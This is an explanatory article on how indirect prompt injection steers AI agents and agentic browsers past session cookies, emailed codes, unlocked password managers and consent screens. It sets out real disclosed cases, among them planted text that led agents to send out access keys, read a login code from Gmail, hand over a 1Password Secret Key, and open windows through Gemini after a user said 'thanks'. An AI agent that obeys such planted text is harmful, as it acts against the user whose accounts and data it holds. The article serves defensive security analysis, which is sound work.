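# Whether attacks set off by ordinary user requests can get past logins and confirmation prompts in AI agents

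## How a harmless request can set off an attack

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using software to click, type, send messages or run commands. People use agents to sort email, answer calendar invitations, fill shopping carts and look up records at work, and most of these jobs require the agent to work in accounts where the user is already signed in. Since 2023, security researchers have shown in one product after another that a stranger can steer an agent by writing text where the agent will read it. In several of these demonstrations, the user had only made a harmless request for a summary of emails or a list of the week's meetings.

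Online services designed logins, one-time codes, consent screens and "are you sure?" prompts for people, on the assumption that what a person does at the keyboard is evidence of what that person wants. That assumption is less reliable when an agent acts for the person, because the service receives the agent's actions instead of the person's.

### The loop, the session and the origin

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in which a web-browsing agent typically runs. At each step, the software gives the model an observation containing the user's task, the conversation so far, the list of open pages, the current page's address, and a rendering of that page. The rendering may be a screenshot, the page's HTML, or the accessibility tree, which is the outline of text and controls that screen readers use.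 The model returns one action, such as a click on a particular button. The browser executes it, and the changed page goes into the next observation. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or when the agent reaches a step limit, which the paper sets at 35.

In the simplest case, the user makes one request at the start. Most of what the model reads after that comes from pages, which can include text from anyone able to write there, such as a product reviewer, a job applicant, or the sender of an invitation.

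When a person signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small token that the browser sends back with every later request. The site treats any request that carries the cookie as the account holder's, so the user doesn't have to type a password for every page. This signed-in state is called a session. An agent in the user's browser sends the same cookies, so a mail service or a shop receives the same requests from the agent as it would from the user. An attacker who can steer the agent therefore doesn't need to get past the login. *PerplexedBrowser*, Zenity Labs' account of an attack that reached a password manager, notes that after the user logs in once, the browser can act under the user's identity.

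Browsers have long protected websites from one another by separating them by origin, the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. The browser stops code from one origin from reading the pages of another, so a malicious recipe site cannot run a script that copies your mail from a webmail service open in the next tab. This rule applies to the code that pages run, so it doesn't stop a user from reading a recipe and then searching her mail for a shopping list, and by itself it doesn't stop an agent from doing the same for her. If text on the recipe page persuades the agent to open her mail and copy something out of it, the browser handles this as two ordinary visits. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, says in CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* (August 2026) that browsers with built-in agents "dismantle the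 security boundary" that browsers have relied on for decades. He doesn't name the boundary, but he probably means the separation of origins.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Text on a web page can influence an agent because the language model receives it in the same sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) as the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model uses this sequence to predict the next token. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give some more weight than others, but the labels are also tokens in the sequence.

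*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. Language models offer no such separation. In the post's example, a recruiter's system tells a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him.

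He expects that this flaw may never be completely fixed, and he suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, an established term in computer security for a program that uses one party's authority on an object chosen by another without checking that the authority and the object belong together. Programmers can usually add the missing check to an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that designers can at best reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. His argument is compatible with models that ignore most planted instructions, provided nobody relies on them to ignore every one.

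The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026). At first the attacker was the user, who typed trick instructions into a chatbot to make it misbehave. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which the user is the victim instead. A third party plants text in content that the model will read, and the model acts on it as if it were an instruction.

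Greshake and colleagues tried this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they built on GPT-4. They found that when the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser read the page the user had open, text on that page influenced the model even if the user could not see it. They also classified the ways an attacker can deliver such text, which include leaving it on a public page for a search to retrieve, emailing it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, and tricking people into pasting it in themselves. They compared processing untrusted text to running untrusted code, which must have seemed a little strong in February 2023, when most of these products could do little more than search and chat. Many of the harms they listed therefore involved deceiving the user, for example with a false summary or a request for a password. But the list already included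 an assistant that reads an email, looks up personal data and sends it off with no human involved.

Brodt and colleagues point out that one poisoned page can reach every user whose application retrieves it, with no extra effort from the attacker for each victim.

### What the user does

Planted text does nothing until an agent reads it, and it is usually the user who brings that about. Security people count the user's share in clicks. A one-click attack needs one ordinary act from the user, and a zero-click attack needs no act beyond what the user would have done anyway. For agents the single "click" can be any of these:

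- opening a link that carries a prompt;
- asking for a task that makes the agent read the planted text (the triggering request);
- giving a polite reply, such as "thanks", which the planted text has turned into a signal.

Anthropic's *Open Claude Desktop with a link* documents an ordinary feature that lets a website, script or other application open the desktop version of Claude, the company's assistant, and pass it some text. In March 2026, *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026), a disclosure by the security company Oasis, described a flaw in the corresponding links to the Claude website. The prompt in a link could include text that the text box did not display. The user saw a normal question and pressed Enter, but Claude also received the hidden text, which directed it to search the user's earlier conversations and upload what it found to the attacker's account. Four months later, *PromptFiction* (Luz,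 2026) reported that one click on a link opened the desktop application and sent the prompt without the user pressing Enter.

Anthropic has fixed both of these flaws. From version 1.1.2321 of Claude Desktop, a prompt that arrives by link stays in the input box until the user sends it. Two other weaknesses also helped the March attack: a redirect that let an attacker hide the link behind a genuine Claude address, and the upload route. Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic has dealt with the redirect but describes the upload route as still reachable.

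The link attacks put the attacker's words in the place reserved for the user's own, rather than in a document the agent reads, so strictly speaking they are not indirect prompt injection. This is arguably worse, since developers train models to do what the user says. The repair restores the requirement that the user press Enter, but the March attack had passed that check when the user could see only part of the text. Pressing Enter is decent evidence only that a user wants to send the text she can read.

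A request can trigger an attack without this kind of bait. Zenity presented a set of such attacks, named AgentFlayer, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. The table draws on *Pwn the Enterprise*, a write-up by Zenity's researchers, and The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*.

| Product | What the attacker planted | What the user asked | What the agent did | Zenity's label |
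|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT connected to Google Drive | Hidden text in a shared document | A summary of a recent meeting | Searched the Drive for access keys and sent them to an outside server | 0click |
| Cursor, a coding tool, connected to the ticket tracker Jira | A support request that became a Jira ticket | To look through the tickets | Collected secret keys from the developer's machine and sent them out | 0click |
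| Salesforce Einstein, an assistant for sales staff | A customer case, through a public web form | A question about the latest cases | Replaced customers' email addresses with ones that the attacker controlled | 0click |
| A customer-service agent built with Microsoft Copilot Studio | A message to the agent itself | Nothing | Gave out the company's customer records | 0click |
| Google Gemini | An email or a calendar invitation | A summary of emails, or a supplier's bank details | Offered a phishing link, or the attacker's bank details | 1click |

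The questions in the third column are the kind these products are built to answer. A sales representative who wants to know about her latest cases can't phrase the question more safely. The attack on Einstein worked where the customer had switched on a ready-made action from Salesforce's library, and Einstein used that action without breaking into anything.

Zenity lists the ChatGPT and Copilot Studio attacks as fixed, meaning that the text it used no longer works, though the underlying weakness may remain. Salesforce said it fixed its case on July 11, 2025. Cursor's makers called theirs a known issue and advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content.

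In August 2026, Zenity returned to Black Hat with attacks on five browsers with built-in agents: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Edge with Copilot. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes one attack in which the attacker sent a single email, the user asked for a summary of the inbox, and the agent shared the user's whole Google Drive with the attacker. CTech reported that some of the companies issued fixes and others replied that the behavior was intended.

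### "Thanks": the Gemini calendar study

A user can also set off an attack by being polite. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using their own accounts and surroundings. In most of the tests, the planted text was in the title of a calendar invitation. An attacker needs little more than the victim's email address to send one. Whether the invitation reaches the calendar depends on whether the user has chosen to accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after responding by email. The researchers think people most likely leave the default setting in place, and add that some plausible attackers, such as a spouse or a colleague, are known senders anyway.

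The user then asked Gemini about upcoming events. In Gemini, one model, the orchestrator, talks to the user, makes a plan and hands the steps to specialized agents for Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and other services. Google isolated these agents so that only the orchestrator can start another agent, and each specialized agent keeps its working context private and returns only its output. This should keep a bad calendar entry from affecting anything but the calendar. However, the calendar agent's output is a list of events that includes their titles, so the planted text reached the orchestrator as part of the correct answer.

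In the home-appliance tests, nothing happened at that point, because the planted instructions took effect only when the user said "thanks" or a similar word. After the user read the list of meetings and thanked Gemini, the orchestrator called the Google Home agent, which turned on the boiler, opened the windows or switched on the lights. On Android phones, thanking Gemini started a Zoom call that streamed the user's video, or opened a web page that revealed the user's approximate location or the titles of six meetings.

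Brodt and colleagues explain that the attack waits for the user's next message to get around a defense called plan-then-execute, in which the system fixes its plan before it reads any outside content. If the user asks for the week's events, the plan is to fetch and list them, and an instruction about windows hidden in a meeting title cannot add a step. But that plan ends once the answer appears, and the user's next message starts a new round of planning with the planted text already in the conversation. "Thanks" contains no task, so the only task left to plan for is the attacker's. The system still technically complies with the sensible rule that actions should follow a message from the user.

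Some scenarios did not need the extra word. In one, the planted text made Google Assistant read out abuse as soon as the user asked about his meetings.

Nassi and colleagues rated fourteen threats with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. A threat's impact grade is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, which cover the equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge and preparation time the attack requires and how much the user has to do. A matrix combines impact and likelihood into a risk level. The critical threats were opening the windows, streaming video, stealing emails and a self-spreading worm. Two more threats were very high, four high, three medium and one low. Ten of the fourteen, or 71 percent, were therefore high or above, though the paper reports 73 percent.

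I would put less weight on the percentage than on the demonstrations.

The grades are the authors' judgments, the disinformation threat rests on another researcher's earlier demonstration, and the paper presents the worm as something attackers could build from the email theft. The attacks involving the boiler, the windows and the video call, however, ran on a live product with a very large number of users.

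The authors reported all this to Google on February 22, 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. Google says it then required the user's explicit approval for risky operations involving Workspace data, other applications or devices, got better at removing suspicious links, and added classifiers that look for planted instructions. It also reran the original attacks, with many variations, in internal tests and reported that the defenses held. The paper contains a second, much lower set of ratings, from very low to medium. These estimate what would follow if developers adopted the authors' own proposals, and they don't measure Google's work. They rest on the untested assumption that an attacker would then need a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defenses and months of preparation.

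### Whose click, and how many

By the definitions above, the calendar attack could count as one-click or zero-click, and published sources label such attacks differently. Nassi and colleagues call it "1/2-click" because the victim does have to ask about meetings or emails, but the average user checks these several times a day. The boiler attack needed two messages from the user, the question and the thanks. Zenity's press release on a calendar attack against the Comet browser, Zenity (2026), uses the label "0-click" in the same sentence that describes a user asking the agent to perform a routine task. Zenity Labs explain that the attack needs nothing further once the user has asked Comet to handle the meeting.

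Zenity's labels from 2025 follow a different rule. A question about sales cases counts as 0click in the table, and a request for an email summary counts as 1click. *Pwn the Enterprise* defines a 1click attack as one where the user performs an ill-advised action, such as clicking a link, and a 0click attack as one where users can do nothing tangible to protect themselves. The difference seems to be whether the agent or the user completes the harm. Einstein changed the customer records by itself, whereas Gemini could only offer a bad link or a false account number, and the user still had to fall for it. This distinction is useful, but it measures whether the user could have avoided the damage, not how much the user did to start it.

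The TRAP benchmark uses "one-click" for a click by the agent, whereas Oasis uses it for a click by a person, so the two measure different mistakes. Korgul and colleagues took replicas of six popular websites, including a shop, a mail service and a calendar, from an existing test environment called REAL. They planted a persuasive button or link in places where outsiders can write, then gave agents 18 everyday tasks, such as summarizing a calendar event, and paired each task with 35 versions of the planted text. An attack succeeds if the agent clicks the planted element, which agents on six models from 2025 did in about a quarter of the runs. Counting clicks avoids a problem with earlier benchmarks, which often had a language model judge whether an agent had completed a long harmful sequence. When an agent started and then stopped, it was hard to tell refusal from incompetence. A click is unambiguous,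 but it shows only that the agent has reached the attacker's page. Korgul and colleagues argue that the rest of the attack can follow from there, because the attacker controls everything the agent reads next.

The label can also affect a risk rating. Under Nassi and colleagues' definitions, their typical attack scores 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge, 3 for preparation time and 2 for user interaction, because the interaction is frequent. The average is 2.5, just above the 2.4 that counts as "very likely". If the trigger were a rarer request, the interaction score would be 1, the average would fall to 2.33 and the attack would be rated "likely". In their matrix, this change lowers a critical threat to very high but moves none of the ten serious threats below high, so the label has a limited effect on the ratings.

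Some attacks are zero-click on any definition. The customer-service agent in the table answers messages from outside without an employee asking it to. Nassi and colleagues expect more such attacks as phones and other devices run a model on each incoming message, for instance to summarize notifications. Some assistants also need fewer requests because they volunteer help. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that propose next steps without a separate request for each one. A seller who controlled only the text about its own product could make the assistant push that product, and in one of three test environments this raised the share of users who authorized the choice by 77 percentage points on average. Language models simulated all the users, so the figure is weak evidence about people. The design matters more here, because the user's only act is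 to approve, at the end, a proposal that an outsider has shaped.

A safeguard should consider what the user's single action proves about what the user wanted, not how many clicks it took. The person who thanked Gemini was the real account holder, in a valid session, and she meant what she typed. A service that checked all of this would have found nothing wrong, and the windows would still have opened.

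## What a login, a one-time code and a passkey prove

When a service lets someone into an account, it may have evidence for any of five claims:

1. This is the account holder's session.
2. Someone holds the second factor, such as the phone that shows a code.
3. A person is physically present at the device.
4. That person meant to authenticate on this occasion.
5. That person wants the action the service is about to carry out.

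Services have usually checked one or two of these claims and assumed the rest. When a browser with a valid cookie sent a bank a request to pay a bill, the bank assumed that somebody was sitting at that browser and had pressed the button intending to pay. Malicious software could already break this assumption, but an agent breaks it in ordinary use, because it clicks and types while the user reads something else or leaves the room. The Gemini calendar attack exploited the last claim, which nobody had checked.

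### How the standards define intent and presence

In its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written mainly for government services, the US standards agency NIST says that a login process demonstrates authentication intent if it requires the person to respond explicitly to each authentication request. Typing in a code from an authenticator app or pushing the button on a security key can count. A face scan may not be enough, because a phone's front camera can capture a face while its owner is doing something else, and in that case NIST requires a tap as well. The aim is to make it harder for anything, "such as malware on the endpoint", to use a person's authenticator without her knowledge.

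NIST grades logins in three levels of assurance. Evidence that someone meant to log in is optional at the lowest level, recommended at the middle one and required only at the highest, which also requires a cryptographic key that cannot leave its hardware. The middle level requires two different factors (something you know, something you have or something you are). A service can therefore meet every requirement of the middle level, including two factors, without any evidence that anyone meant to log in.

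W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard behind passkeys, usually called WebAuthn, defines both user presence and user verification. A passkey is a private key that a phone, computer or security key uses to sign a challenge from a website, which checks the signature with the matching public key. A test of user presence shows only whether someone interacted with the device that holds the key, typically by touching it, so anyone's touch will pass. For user verification, the device also checks a fingerprint, PIN or password before it signs. This shows that the same user, as far as the device can determine, was present each time. It does not identify that person to the website, so two people who have both enrolled fingerprints on a family tablet cannot be told apart.

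W3C defines user consent separately, writing that it "encompasses reading and understanding prompts". A touch can express consent, but a touch sensor cannot detect whether the user read or understood the prompt. The consent also covers only the "ceremony", the standard's term for registering a key or signing in with it. An ordinary passkey login does not cover later actions, although some systems have a key sign the details of a single payment.

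A new passkey on an account does not prove that the user touched anything when it was created. A site may ask the browser to create a passkey without a prominent dialog if the browser has recently handled a login there and the user has agreed to passkeys being created this way. The browser then tells the authenticator to require neither presence nor verification, unless these can be tested during the process. This exception probably helps to move people off passwords, and it applies only to creating a passkey. Signing in with one still includes a test of presence or verification.

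### What happens when an agent meets a check

When an attacker steers an agent towards a protected account, the agent may not face a check at all, because the user has recently passed it and the service does not require it again. If the agent does face a check, it may pass it without the user intending this. The check can also stop the agent if it requires something the agent cannot supply, such as a physical touch.

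Which of these happens depends partly on where the agent runs. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents that run as an extension in the user's browser, with access to her active sessions, from agents that open a fresh browser on her machine or run on a remote machine. Fresh and remote browsers generally start signed out. Some remote agents, including OpenAI's Operator, let the user sign in during a task and keep her signed in for later tasks, so the difference can shrink with use. The table assumes an agent in the user's own browser.

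| Safeguard | Which claim it tests | Can the agent meet it without the user? | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | The account holder's session | Yes, the browser sends it automatically | The agent never reaches the login |
| Password re-entry | Presence, inferred from knowing the password | Yes, if a password manager fills it in; no, if the user has to type it | Met without her intention, or holds |
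| Code sent by email | Second factor, in the form of access to the mailbox | Yes, if the mailbox is open in the same browser | Met without her intention |
| Code from an authenticator app | Second factor, and intent if she types the code | No, if only her phone shows the code | Holds |
| Push prompt on a phone | Second factor and intent | No, but she may approve it without checking | Holds if she refuses |
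| Passkey with fingerprint | Second factor, presence and intent | No | Holds for the login, but not for later actions |
| Unlocked password manager | The account holder's session, from an earlier unlocking | Yes, until it locks again | The agent never reaches the unlock step |
| Browser's user-gesture rule | Presence, within the last few seconds | Often, if the browser treats the agent's clicks as input | Met without her intention |

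None of these safeguards tests whether the person wants the action. The passkey comes closest, and it stops at the login.

NIST does not count cookies as authenticators; they only keep a session going after a login. To confirm that the user is still present, services are supposed to end sessions and ask for a new login. At the middle level, NIST recommends doing so after 24 hours at most, or after one hour without activity. At the highest level, the limits are 12 hours and 15 minutes. However, any activity in the session resets the inactivity timer, so if an agent keeps clicking, the timer can't detect that the user has left. Shorter limits wouldn't help much anyway, because the attacks discussed here begin with a request from the user, who has probably just been active.

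Device-bound session credentials, a newer technology, tie the session to a key on the user's machine, so a thief can't copy the cookie and use it elsewhere. They defend well against theft, but they don't stop an agent from misusing the session, because the agent works in the browser where the cookie already is.

The same reasoning applies when a user connects an assistant to her files or calendar through an access token, which lets one application use another on her behalf. NIST forbids services from treating such a token alone as a sign that the user is present, because it may remain valid long after she has left.

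Services also look for signs of fraud during a session. NIST's list of these signs includes location, network address, device characteristics, patterns of use and typing rhythm. An agent in the user's browser has the same device, address and location as the user. Its typing rhythm might differ, but from this the service could learn only that an agent was acting, which the user may have wanted.

When a service asks for a password again, receiving the right one doesn't prove that the user typed it, approved it or knew about it, because a password manager may have filled the field without asking. NIST requires services to accept passwords from password managers, including by autofill, because people who use them are more likely to choose strong passwords. NIST also warns that if services ask for credentials too often, people find ways to cache them, which negates authentication intent and hides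 how recently anyone actually authenticated.

Push prompts have a different weakness. NIST no longer accepts the kind where the user compares two numbers and presses "approve", because people approved without comparing. Attackers had also learned to send repeated prompts until someone approved one to make them stop. NIST now requires someone to transfer a secret between the login page and the phone, for example by typing into the phone a number shown on the page. This is better evidence that the person on the phone is taking part in that login. An agent can't complete this step alone, but it could start the login, and a user who thinks her task requires it may well type in the number. The check would then correctly confirm that she meant to authenticate, even though the login served a task she didn't ask for.

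### The user-gesture rule in browsers

The last row of the table is a check that browsers apply to websites. For example, a page cannot open a pop-up window unless the user has just interacted with it. MDN's *Transient activation* explains that this permission lapses after a short time and that some functions use it up. Each browser sets its own time limit. WebKit's *The User Activation API*, by the makers of Safari's engine, describes a hidden timer for each tab that may run for a few seconds. Eric (2020), in *Browser Basics User Gestures*, gives five seconds for Chrome, a figure he last verified in June 2025.

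According to MDN's *Sticky activation*, pressing most keys activates a page, but moving the mouse or turning its wheel does not, because people do these things without meaning to interact. The HTML standard also requires the browser to have marked the event as trusted, as quoted in a bug report by Nguyen (2023), in *[user-activation] Fix html/user-activation/activation-trigger-pointerevent.html WPT*. Browsers mark input they deliver themselves as trusted, but not clicks that a page's own script generates.

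So the rule treats any click that doesn't come from the website as the user's. Eric calls it a weak protection even against websites, because it sometimes grants a privilege nobody meant to give and sometimes blocks an action the user wanted. An agent is a harder case because it is neither the website nor the user. Browser developers' own test of the rule, Searchfox's *Test for click activation trigger*, loads a browser automation tool, which suggests that software can produce clicks that satisfy the rule. Iqbal (2026) argues more generally in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that pop-up rules, camera prompts and the address bar all rely on the user to perform each action and see each page.

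A browser normally asks before a site can use the camera, but it can remember the answer. Shapira and colleagues describe a user who has already allowed a meeting site to use her camera and microphone. An agent in her browser inherits that permission, so text planted in a page could lead it to join an unwanted meeting with both switched on. The browser would not ask her again, because she gave permission weeks earlier for a different meeting.

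### A login code in an open mailbox

Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes a July 2025 test of Perplexity's Comet browser by Brave, a browser company that was developing its own agent. The attacker had hidden text behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When the user opened the page and clicked the button for a summary, Comet looked up her email address in her Perplexity account, had Perplexity send a one-time login code to that address, read the code in her signed-in Gmail, and posted the address and code in a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over her Perplexity account.

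The agent didn't have to log in to Gmail because the user had already done so and her session was still open. Even if she had used a strong second factor when she logged in, it would not have stopped the agent. Perplexity did require a one-time code, which the agent got from her email.

An emailed code works as a second factor against some attackers. A thief who has bought a list of stolen passwords, for example, still can't read the victim's mail. Two factors are better than one because the attacker has to succeed twice. But an agent that can open both the mailbox and the login page has everything both steps require, so whoever steers it has to succeed only once. In the Brave case, the email address and the code were enough to sign in, without a password.

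NIST's rule for separate channels describes this problem almost exactly, although that part of the guidelines doesn't discuss agents. A code may travel by a second channel that ends on the same device as the login, provided that the device doesn't leak information between the channels "without the claimant's participation". An agent that reads the user's mail and uses the code elsewhere creates such a leak. It could do the same with text messages that she also receives in a browser tab, or with backup codes that she keeps in an online document. The code must be somewhere the agent can't read, not just in a different application.

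The attack also weakens the code as evidence of intent. NIST accepts typing a code as an explicit response because it assumes the account holder types it, but in this attack she neither asked for the code nor saw it.

NIST prohibits sending authentication codes by email because a password alone may open the mailbox and others can intercept or reroute messages in transit. The ban exempts codes used to validate an address or recover an account. Account recovery by email is very common, and an agent with access to an open mailbox can use a recovery email about as easily as a login code. Zenity reports that its researchers got a different browser agent to complete password resets from inside the victim's signed-in accounts.

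For account recoveries, NIST requires a notice to the account holder at all the electronic addresses on file, which can include a phone number. This notice may be the first the user hears of the recovery outside the browser. It comes too late to prevent the recovery, but it lets her dispute it.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on July 25, 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix on July 27, which Brave found incomplete the next day. A test on August 13 suggested that a later fix had worked, and Brave published its account on August 20. After publication, further testing showed that Perplexity had still not fully dealt with this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, a follow-up covering other products, Chaikin and Sahib call indirect prompt injection a systemic problem for AI browsers.

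Brave competes with Perplexity, so it had an interest in the result, but Perplexity's acknowledgment makes that a minor concern. The dates are more useful because they show that a company can block one demonstration without changing what the agent can read.

### An unlocked password manager

The password manager 1Password has a login designed to withstand password theft. Signing in on a new device requires the account password and a Secret Key, a long code that the user's own device generates and the company can't recover. Zenity Labs found that once a user had signed in, the 1Password browser extension by default stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically signed the user in to the 1Password website, without asking for the account password again. In September 2025, Perplexity and 1Password announced a partnership that brought the extension to Comet.

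In March 2026, Zenity Labs published two attacks on Comet used with 1Password. In both, the attacker planted text in the description of a calendar invitation, far below the ordinary meeting details, and the user asked Comet to handle the meeting. In the first attack, Comet opened her vault on the 1Password website, displayed a stored username and password, and sent them to the attacker. In the second, it changed the password of the 1Password account itself to one the attacker had chosen, and sent the attacker the account's email address and Secret Key. Comet then reported that it had dealt with the meeting.

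The agent didn't have to log in here either, because the extension did it. The site required the current password before the agent could change it, and the extension filled that in too. This requirement protects against someone who finds an unattended laptop and doesn't know the password, but not against an agent with an unlocked password manager. The Secret Key keeps out an attacker who has only the password, but it didn't stop the agent, which was already in the user's account, where the key can be displayed.

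Zenity reported both attacks to 1Password and Perplexity on November 3, 2025. On November 24, 1Password concluded that the behavior was not a vulnerability in its product. It published an advisory and added new protection on January 30, 2026, and Perplexity introduced its measures on February 13. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* shows that a second fix Perplexity shipped that month was for a different attack, on local files.

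Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, maintain that 1Password's security boundary held. They say nobody broke the encryption or bypassed a control, and the agent could do only what a signed-in user could do. The extension fills credentials only on websites that match the saved address, handles one item at a time, and always asks before it fills in a credit card or contact details. Neither an agent nor anyone else can use a locked extension until the user unlocks it.

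All of this appears to be true, and some of it is valuable. A page can't hide or cover the card prompt. Matching the address matters too, because *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the web agents it tested usually gave private information to forged login pages. But in Zenity's attacks the agent was on the real 1Password website, where filling in the password was correct. The one-item limit applies to the extension, and it matters little once an attacker has the whole account.

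The disagreement is over what the boundary should test. 1Password tests whether someone has unlocked the extension, and in this case someone had. On the company's forum in February 2026, a user asked why the website didn't require a password at this point (dragon1, 2026, *Security issue or feature browser extension auto login into management console*). An employee answered that automatic sign-in was an intended feature, because the user had already authenticated and unlocked the extension. But Hall and Sen recommend switching the feature off so that the extension can't sign in "without explicit user intent", and in doing so they concede that an unlocked extension is no evidence of intent.

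The setting added in January lets users turn off automatic sign-in to the website. Zenity Labs also list a control that makes the extension ask before it fills in a password, and they say the attack would have been impossible with both turned on. Neither was on by default when they published. Automatic sign-in and the long unlock period were still standard, so users who didn't know about the problem were the most exposed.

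In a forum thread of July 27, 2026, *'Unlock 1Password.com using the extension' function missing*, hegguardo (2026) asked where the automatic unlocking had gone, and a 1Password employee replied that the company had temporarily disabled it. While it remains disabled, users don't need to find the January setting to be protected from automatic sign-in. However, an extension that fills in the account password without asking for confirmation could still help an agent get past the login page.

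In February, Perplexity improved its detection of planted instructions and made Comet stricter about asking before sensitive actions. It also let users bar the agent from chosen websites, though they have to add each site themselves. Zenity Labs considers this last measure the strongest, since it works whatever the agent has read, and it would have prevented the whole attack.

### What a second factor would have changed

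In the Brave case, a second factor on Gmail would have made no difference, because the user was already logged in when the agent opened it. A second factor on the Perplexity account would have stopped the attacker from signing in with the emailed code alone, if it was a passkey or a code shown only on the user's phone. The agent could still have read her mail.

Zenity Labs also conclude that a second factor on the 1Password account would have kept the attacker from signing in to the vault, even with the new password and the Secret Key. The user would still have been left with a password she didn't know. Single sign-on, where employees log in through a central account, would have protected a company better, because neither an employee nor an agent in her browser can reset the password without an administrator's approval. Neither arrangement would have stopped the first attack, in which the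 agent read a login from the open vault.

A second factor thus helps once the attacker tries to sign in from his own machine. Until then, the agent is working in the user's browser, in a session that has already passed that check. An attacker who wants lasting control of an account will probably face the second factor, but he may never need to sign in if he just wants to copy a document, change a bank detail or steal a single stored password.

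When passwords are stolen from a vault, the outcome depends on what second factors the other accounts use and where the user keeps them. The 1Password extension can also fill in one-time codes saved with a login, and people store recovery codes in their vaults too. This is convenient and still stops a thief who has only a leaked password, but an agent that can use the unlocked vault can get both the password and the code.

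## Whether an agent's click can stand in for the user's

When an application requests access to a person's account at another service, the service usually shows her a consent screen. The screen lists the application, the account and the permissions requested, and has a button to approve them. A scheduling tool can get access to her calendar this way without learning her password. Many of these screens follow a standard called OAuth. The service treats a click on the button as the account holder's, since she is the one who signed in.

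Criminals have long tried to get people to press it. In consent phishing, the attacker registers an application with the service and lures a signed-in user to the genuine consent screen, where she approves it. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, argues that an attacker may no longer need to fool her, because an agent in her session can press the button too. The argument runs as follows:

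1. The agent's requests carry the user's authority, because the browser sends her session cookie with them.
2. A third party who can write text where the agent reads can choose what the agent acts on.
3. When the request reaches the service, nothing compares the third party's choice with what the user asked for.
4. The agent can therefore answer a consent screen meant for the account holder, although she has made only a harmless request.

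The attacks through an open mailbox and an unlocked password manager leave little doubt that agents act with the user's authority. It is less clear how easily outsiders can control what an agent does, because models differ in how well they resist such attacks and their makers keep training them to resist. Services also differ in whether they check that a request matches what the user wants.

### The confused deputy

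The argument follows a story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how customers used the programming language. It kept these in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for his debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

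The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and the customer only had to supply the file's name. Hardy considers checks that might have prevented this and finds a problem with each. The compiler couldn't reject every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. A list of forbidden names would have needed a new entry for every new sensitive file. The code had been correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the staff gave the compiler its extra permission.

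His remedy is a capability, a single item that both identifies a file and permits its holder to write to it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and he couldn't have given it one for the billing records because he had none. Tymshare first tried a more modest fix, letting the compiler declare whose permission it was using for each file, but the programmers soon found that some applications needed more than two such permissions.

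Web services are now in much the same position as those programmers. Their consent screens worked fairly well when the signed-in user also decided what to click. Adding an agent to the browser changes this, even though the service's code stays the same, because the agent acts with the authority of the user's session and a page it reads can determine what it approves.

The comparison is imperfect because the compiler could not judge whether the customer should be writing to the billing file. A language model has access to both the user's request and the page, and may detect that they don't match. David C's warning that a model is an "inherently confusable" deputy is compatible with this, but it means that the user's protection depends on the model's judgment.

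### Forged requests and disguised buttons

Websites have dealt with confused deputies before, in cross-site request forgery. A malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where she is signed in. The browser attaches her cookie, so the site treats the request as hers. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* gives the example of a page with a hidden form that submits itself as soon as the page loads and transfers money out of the visitor's bank account. *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) describes a similar flaw in Gmail in 2007, which let a malicious site send requests that Gmail accepted as part of the visitor's session.

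The standard defenses test where a request came from:

- **A secret token.** The service puts an unpredictable value in its own page and accepts a request only if it includes that value. Another site can't read the page, so it can't supply the value.
- **A header from the browser.** The browser adds a line to the request that shows which site started it. Barth and colleagues proposed a header called Origin for this purpose. Browsers now also send one that classifies each request as coming from the same site, from another site or directly from the user.
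- **A restricted cookie.** The service marks its cookie so that the browser leaves it out of some or all requests that other sites start.

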